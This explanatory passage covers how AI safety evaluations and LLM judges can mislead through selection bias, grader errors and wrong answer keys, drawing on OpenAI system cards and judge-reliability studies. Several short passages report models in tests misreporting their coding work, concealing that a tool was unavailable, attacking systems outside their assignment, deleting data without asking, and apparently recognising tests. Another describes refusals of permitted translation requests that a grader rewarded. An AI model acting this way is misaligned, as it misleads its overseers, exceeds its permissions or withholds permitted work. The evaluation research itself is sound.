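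*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's researchers made their predictions for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcome, but analyzed the three earlier releases retrospectively. They excluded some kinds of conversations, including those with attached files, so the results apply only to part of ChatGPT's traffic.

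The researchers also tried to predict the same rates from hard prompts, which were adversarially selected conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that simulation did better. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in the GPT-5.4 study, simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. The hard prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

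A representative sample of prompts can show roughly how common ordinary failures are, but it can miss rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million turns, a sample of 100,000 turns will miss it nine times out of ten. A hard set can still show that such a failure is possible. In its comparison of the two approaches, OpenAI therefore recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks and simulation for more common ones.

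Other researchers can't repeat OpenAI's estimates because they don't have its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether published conversations could be used instead, so that governments and independent researchers could run similar tests.

### Translation requests and small categories

The GPT-5.5 card also includes a case in which the grader made an error. On the hard hate prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 94.3%, so the failure rate appeared to have more than doubled. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its policies allow such translations, so GPT-5.5's answers did not violate them. OpenAI left the score in the table and explained it in a note.

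This is the safety-test equivalent of a wrong answer key. It can also reward the wrong behaviour, since a model that refused to translate the text would have passed. Some of GPT-5.4's higher score may have come from such refusals. OpenAI now also tests whether models refuse harmless requests, which would expose these refusals if the test includes translations.

OpenAI looked for an error because the score had dropped. If the grader had wrongly passed a few harmful replies, the score would have risen, and probably nobody would have checked.

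Some categories also seem to be very small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, lists extremism scores for six models. Each is 90.6%, 92.5% or 94.3%, which match 48, 49 and 50 out of 53. If the set has 53 conversations, one reply changes the score by nearly 2 points, and the standard error of a score of 92.5% is about 3.6 points. The drop in the extremism score from 100% to 92.5% in the GPT-5.5 card would then be only four failures, too few to rule out chance.

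Scores from different cards are hard to combine into a longer record because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and prompts over time. It warns that earlier scores are generally not comparable with new ones. For comparison, each card includes new runs of a few recent models.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI also selects on failure when it tests factual accuracy, using ChatGPT conversations in which users of an earlier model had reported a factual error. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. The test also leaves out errors that users didn't notice, which may be more harmful.

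According to the GPT-5.5 card, the model's claims on this test were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The first figure can't be literally true if GPT-5.4 was right more than about 81% of the time, so OpenAI probably means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%.

OpenAI attributes the difference between the two figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If GPT-5.4 makes 10 claims in a response and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of its responses contain an error. If GPT-5.5 lowers that chance to 3.85% but makes 12 or 13 claims, the share of responses with an error is still about 39%, so a user who reads whole answers would hardly notice the improvement.

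The August 2026 card allows a rough check for selection bias because it includes two other sets of prompts, one representing fact-heavy conversations and the other made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on both of these sets and on the flagged conversations. If the improvement on the flagged conversations had come mainly from how users selected them, it should have been larger there than on the fact-heavy ones. The bias may be small because the flagged errors came from several earlier models, not only GPT-5.5 Instant.

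OpenAI has since added a second measure, how often a model repeats the specific error that the user reported. Selection affects this measure more because the earlier model, by definition, made that error in every conversation. A new model will almost certainly repeat it less often even if it is no more accurate. The result shows real progress only if the overall error rate falls too.

### A decline that live traffic did not show

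OpenAI now also uses simulated users to test how its models handle conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A language model plays a person in distress and responds to what the tested model writes. OpenAI grades every reply, not just the last. It built these simulations, too, around cases that its existing models handled badly.

In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on the self-harm simulations, compared with 96.7% for the version of GPT-5.5 Instant that it replaced. Its share of unsafe replies was three times as high, a statistically significant difference. In live experiments, however, OpenAI saw no increase in undesired responses about self-harm. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and look into the discrepancy between the two results.

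The simulations may concentrate on situations that hardly ever arise, in which case a real decline in safety there would make little difference to ordinary users. But the live experiments may also have been too small to detect a decline. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in a million. If 1% of the replies to those messages were unsafe before the update and 2% after it, the number of unsafe replies would rise from about 5 to 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a small increase matters when the failures involve suicide, so the live result is reassuring only if the experiments were very large.

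### Prompts written to defeat earlier models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests about biology, violence and computer security when the prompt is designed to get around its training. Other language models, which OpenAI calls attackers, wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused most of them, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer. OpenAI notes that this gap was to be expected given how the prompts were made, and that the older models' scores don't represent real traffic.

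The selection favours Astra, as it favoured the successor in the first section's example. Astra would probably have part of its lead over Sol even if it were no more robust.

The test also checks whether training on attackers' prompts has made Astra more robust in general or has only taught it to recognise one attacker's style. Half the prompts in the test came from a held-out attacker, whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. If Astra does about as well on that half as on the other, it has learned more than one attacker's style.

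The held-out half doesn't remove the selection bias, because prompts that a new attacker writes against old models still favour the new model. To remove it, each model has to be tested on prompts written against that model. OpenAI's other robustness test comes closer to this, because its attackers adapt to the tested model's replies during the conversation. Astra also improved on its predecessors in that test, against held-out attackers quite different from those used in training. This result is stronger evidence of real progress than Astra's lead on the fixed prompts.

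The same card also compares tests designed to provoke bad behaviour with a more representative one. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, Astra did so 75% less often than Sol. When a search tool was unavailable, Astra failed to mention this 90% less often than Sol. In the hardest tasks from a security benchmark, Sol attacked systems outside its assignment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

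OpenAI also resampled 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. Astra's count was 53% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the runs are independent. As with the mental-health update, the new model improved on every measure, but it improved less on the representative tasks than on the tests built from failures. Selection may not fully explain this difference, because the tests also cover different kinds of behaviour.

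Resampling is harder for tasks like these because the model runs programs and uses other systems. OpenAI used a language model to simulate the responses of those programs and systems. A judge comparing the new runs with the originals picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even representative tasks will give too favourable a result. Among tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

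### Broader and independent tests

OpenAI has continued to use hard sets. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still has sections on challenging prompts and on conversations that users flagged. It also has a section on MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark that OpenAI released in September and developed with help from more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and left out everyday stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else.

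An outside group can compare companies' models without starting from one company's failures. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results for 77 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. It made the simulations more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek mental-health support from their chatbots. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes had trouble with less clear cases, such as role-play and creative writing about suicide. This supports OpenAI's finding that its models have improved, and suggests that the improvement is uneven.

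OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reports scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, along with more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and therefore treats similar scores as a decline. A prompt written to provoke a failure may be especially easy to recognise as a test, in which case a high score could mean either that the model has stopped failing or that it has learned to recognise the tests.

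## What happens when the grader cannot answer the question

A judge can grade a short answer such as "Michio Sugeno" by comparing it with the answer key. It can't grade a page of reasoning that way, because a correct response may differ from the reference at every step and a wrong one may look sound throughout. On a hard benchmark, the judge often can't solve the prompt itself. Its verdicts are then much less reliable unless it has a correct reference answer, and its mistakes mostly raise the scores.

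### Financial questions graded by experts and by models

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must be able to answer a question itself to grade other answers to it. Analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question concerns a two-year lease on telephones, with $3,000 due at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year, and asks how it affects the accounts after nine months. The answer is an expense of $7,875, of which $4,875 is still to be paid.

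Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark for which GPT-4 had written the reference answers. They found that 15 of the 40 references were wrong or badly reasoned, and rewrote them. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3.

Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. All three gave the same clear verdict on only 54%. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% on which the graders reached no majority or mostly chose "not sure". This probably made the LLM judges look better than they were, since those responses were likely the hardest to grade.

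Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one task they marked single responses correct or incorrect, and in the other they picked the correct response from a pair. They judged without a reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with the expert's.

### Agreement corrected for chance

The results are in Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for matches due to chance:

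κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater kept their own share of passes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 10 of 100 responses to hard prompts, but only five of the responses they pass are the same. They agree on those five passes and on 85 failures, or 90% of the responses. By chance they would both pass a response 1% of the time and both fail it 81% of the time, so p_e is 82% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. A judge that failed every response would also agree with the expert 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. On an easier set where both pass half the responses, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

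Kappa therefore shows when most of a judge's agreement comes from the many obvious failures in a hard set. But kappa also depends on the share of passes, so it isn't safe to compare kappas from sets with very different pass rates. The paired task avoids most of this problem because every pair has one correct and one incorrect response. The table shows the results of the paired task, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

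| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, expert's reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own answer as reference | Failed, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

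Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had failed. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 corresponds to choosing the correct response at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Giving a judge its own answer as the reference didn't help on these questions, because that answer was wrong. The expert's reference restored most of the lost agreement, and even let a small judge outperform a large one that had no reference. On single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 overall with the expert's reference, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without one.

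Part of the benefit of the expert's reference comes from the study's design. The human graders saw the same reference and were told to grade as if it were correct, even if they found an error in it, so a judge that followed it was bound to agree with them more. At least one of the checked references does contain an error. It gives an appraised value of $550,744,249 instead of the question's $550,750,000, but the rounded answer is the same.

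### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also edited the expert references to make them wrong. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa for single responses was 0.69 with the correct reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong one. It was 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question, so a subtly wrong reference lowered kappa far more than an irrelevant one. The judges' most common error was marking correct responses wrong. When the references were GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were correct, kappa was 0.61. This suggests that a reference's value depends mostly on whether it is correct, rather than on who wrote it.

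Some judges disregard a reference that contradicts what they have learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference supplied. Half the responses matched the new reference and half matched the old one. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every response. The judges' main error was rejecting responses that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

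Either behaviour causes trouble in a hard set, where wrong answer keys are common. A judge like GPT-5 will apply a wrong key and fail the models that answered correctly. A judge like GPT-4o will sometimes overrule the key and give them credit. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o do this when the key mixed up annuities and retirement accounts. But it can only correct errors it detects, and it may also overrule a correct key when its own answer is wrong. Two judges can therefore score the same responses differently even with the same key.

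### Recognising a right answer is about as hard as finding one

Grading may be easier than solving, since the judge has a finished answer in front of it. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 pairs of responses to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one right and one wrong. The benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others, because a model that answers a question inconsistently should also have trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones.

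GPT-4o picked the right response in 56.6% of the pairs and solved 54.6% of the underlying questions itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both tasks. The match is less meaningful for GPT-4o because the selection had already removed every question that it always solved or always failed. For each of the four models tested, judging was easier than solving in mathematics and harder in programming. GPT-4o judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly and solved 59% of the problems, while in programming it judged 60% of the pairs correctly and solved 74% of the problems.

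Tan and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and required it to prefer the right response both times. A judge that guessed independently each time would pass only a quarter of the pairs, rather than the 50% they give for random guessing when discussing the lowest scores. GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simpler prompt was therefore poor but not quite random.

JudgeBench is a hard set with GPT-4o as the target model. To check how this affected the ranking, Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Claude led GPT-4o by 7.7 points on the pairs built from GPT-4o's responses (64.3% to 56.6%) but trailed it by 9.1 points on the pairs built from its own (44.8% to 53.9%). Which model judged better therefore depended on whose inconsistent answers the researchers had collected.

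Newer judges do far better on the original pairs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right response about 96% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o under their scoring. These models can probably solve most of the questions, and the wrong responses are GPT-4o's mistakes from 2024. The result fits the rule that judges grade well on questions they can solve. It is weak evidence of how well the same judges would grade answers to prompts that today's best models fail.

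### A judge's rank depends on the test

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, MT-Bench and a third benchmark, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where people labelled the response they preferred, and 20th on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench. Some of this movement is noise, because all 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so tiny differences decided their order. On JudgeBench the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could easily end up with one that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

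The judges' agreement rates on MT-Bench, from 79% to 85%, were also far above their kappas. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one in three because there are three verdicts ("A", "B" and "tie"). But 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78, so chance agreement can't explain the whole gap. They left out the pairs that people had called ties when they calculated the agreement rate, as Reka did for Vibe-Eval. If they included those pairs in kappa, that difference could explain much of the gap.

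Some judges also favour the response in a particular position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins departed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Yet Qwen's reliability was 0.992 out of 1 when it repeated the same comparisons. Running a judge several times and averaging the results, as Reka did with Core, removes random variation but not a consistent bias.

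The order of the responses mattered more on harder material. Among 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed when the responses were swapped rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, although Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent. Response length had almost no effect on any of the 21 judges, although earlier studies had found that it sways judges. Norman and colleagues used one prompt for all the judges and turned off reasoning in models that reason before answering, so other set-ups could give different figures.

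### Judges that grade their own developer's models

Companies often use one of their own models to grade their rivals' models. Krumdick and colleagues compared how often judge models passed their own wrong responses and those of other models. On average, judges passed their own wrong responses more often, whatever reference answer they had. The difference was largest when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference, and smaller with the expert's reference.

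A judge can favour its own answers without recognising its own style. If it miscalculates a lease expense when answering, it will probably make the same mistake when grading, pass its own response and fail a rival's correct one. This self-preference should be strongest on a hard set written against the judge, because the judge has failed every prompt in it. Selecting those prompts lowers the target model's score and self-preference raises it, but there is no reason for the two biases to cancel.

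Related models may share blind spots. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had one model answer questions that came with a misleading cue, such as a claim that leading experts favoured a certain option. A second model then reviewed its reasoning and gave the final answer. With the claim about experts, Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 66.5% of the time. A chain of two Qwen models reached 74.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B followed by GPT-4o reached 82.8%. The chain with GPT-4o also did better on two of the other three kinds of cue.

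This is only indirect evidence about related judges. The Qwen chain began with a much smaller model, so it had more errors to correct. Using a reviewer from a different model family does not guarantee improvement either. When the user stated a preferred answer, GPT-4o's review slightly lowered accuracy, and Kimi-K2.5, which was the best at resisting most cues when working alone, was a poor reviewer of Qwen's work.

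Judges can also favour models that aren't related to them. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that, on mathematical problems, judges tended to prefer the answers of stronger models even when those answers were wrong. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably more convincing. An independent judge would avoid self-preference but could still overrate stronger models.

### Experts disagree, and reviewers miss errors

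Human grading of difficult work is slow, and experts often disagree. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on tasks from many occupations, such as preparing reports and other documents. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so comparing one model with one human on every task would take over 220 hours. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, about as often as the clinicians who rated OpenAI's mental-health responses.

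OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The report describes this as only 5 points below the agreement between experts, but the gap in accuracy may be somewhat larger. On the same assumptions as for the clinicians, experts who agree with each other 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

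*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a larger failure in law. Three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public contract disputes. An automatic judge's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's. The committee's members were disappointed by how imprecisely the models read the statutes.

Graders all accepting the same convincing mistake is worse than graders disagreeing, because disagreement at least shows that something is uncertain. Tan and colleagues argue that people without the time or knowledge to check a hard answer may prefer a longer or more plausible-sounding one, though they did not measure how often this happens. Two earlier cases suggest that it does happen. Reka's expert panel graded Vibe-Eval responses much more harshly than the ordinary raters had, and FrontierMath's second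 reviewers missed most of its errors.

### How a judge's errors change the score

Two error rates determine how far a judge distorts a score. Let t be the true score, s the probability that the judge passes a right answer and c the probability that it fails a wrong one. The observed score p consists of right answers that pass and wrong answers that pass:

p = ts + (1 − t)(1 − c)

Solving for t gives the true score:

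t = (p + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

The table uses a judge that passes 95% of right answers and fails 80% of wrong ones.

| True score | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% | 27.5% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 14% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 76% | 4% | 80% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 2% | 87.5% |

Most answers on a hard set are wrong, so a judge's errors tend to raise the score. Suppose a judge passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. At a true score of 10%, the wrong passes add 18 points and the wrong failures subtract only half a point, so about two-thirds of the answers it passes are wrong. The errors also shrink differences between models. If one model's true score is 10% and another's is 30%, the observed gap is 15 points instead of 20. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true score of 80%, and above that the observed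 score is too low.

A generous judge can thus make a hard set look easier than it is, which may have happened when Core graded Vibe-Eval. It can also look reliable if the developer checks it on easy prompts. On a set where models score 90%, this judge is correct 93.5% of the time. On a set where they score 10%, it is correct only 81.5% of the time, although s and c haven't changed.

c will probably fall as well, because the judge can't solve the hard prompts. Suppose the developer measures c on ordinary prompts and finds 90%. Correcting the observed 27.5% with that value gives a true score of about 21%, twice the real 10%. The developer has to measure both rates on the hard prompts or on similar ones. c needs the most care, because at a true score of 10%, a 3-point error in c shifts the corrected score by more than 3 points.

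The rates can also differ from model to model. Suppose a company's model and a rival's both have a true score of 20%. The company's judge passes 95% of right answers from either model, but it passes 30% of its own model's wrong answers and only 15% of the rival's. The observed scores are 43% and 31%, so the company's model leads by 12 points despite having the same ability. If the company corrects both scores with the average value of c, 77.5%, they become about 28% and 12%, which widens the false lead to nearly 17 points. Using each model's own value of c brings both scores back to 20%.

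### Correcting automatic grades with a human sample

A developer can measure these rates by having experts grade a sample of the responses the judge already graded. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds the judge's two rates into the score estimate and can let them vary by type of response. According to the paper, most evaluations either take the judge's verdicts as correct or rely on informal fixes, such as running the judge several times.

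The simplest correction takes the judge's pass rate over all responses and subtracts the amount by which its pass rate exceeds the experts' on the sample. If the judge passes 27.5% of several thousand responses, and on a random sample of 200 it passes 28% where the experts pass 10%, the estimate is 27.5 − 18, or 9.5%. This removes the judge's bias on average, but here the estimate is less precise than one from the experts' grades alone, because subtracting so many wrong passes adds more noise than the extra responses remove. With the judge in the table and a true score of 10%, the standard error is about 2.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the experts' 200 grades.

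One can give the judge's verdicts less weight so that they never make the estimate worse. Even with the best weighting and unlimited automatic grades, this judge would replace only about a quarter of the expert grades needed when the true score is 10%, compared with more than half when it is 50%. Automatic grading saves the least expert time on hard sets, where expert time costs the most.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The savings in its experiments were even smaller. This limit is likely to apply when developers test a new model that is stronger than any available judge.

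Choosing which responses the experts grade can help more than a better formula. Out of 1,000 responses at a true score of 10%, the judge in the table passes 275, of which 180 are wrong, and fails 725, of which five are right, so most of the uncertainty is in the passes. If about two-thirds of the expert grades go to passes and the rest to failures, with each group weighted by its real size, the developer needs about 60% fewer grades than with a random sample and no judge. Checking only the passes could only lower the score, which is the reverse of what happens when experts audit only the failures.

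All these methods assume that the experts are right. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human labels may no longer be a reliable standard, and that judges trained on them inherit the raters' biases. By the same formula, if experts pass 95% of right answers but also 10% of wrong ones, a model with a true score of 10% will get 18.5%. A correction based on their grades will also converge on 18.5%, and a larger sample will narrow the error bar without bringing the estimate closer to 10%.

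If a convincing wrong answer fools both the judge and the experts, their agreement and kappa will be high, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Independent errors are easier to find, since several experts can grade the same response and discuss their disagreements. To find shared errors, someone has to work out the answer without seeing the response or the reference.
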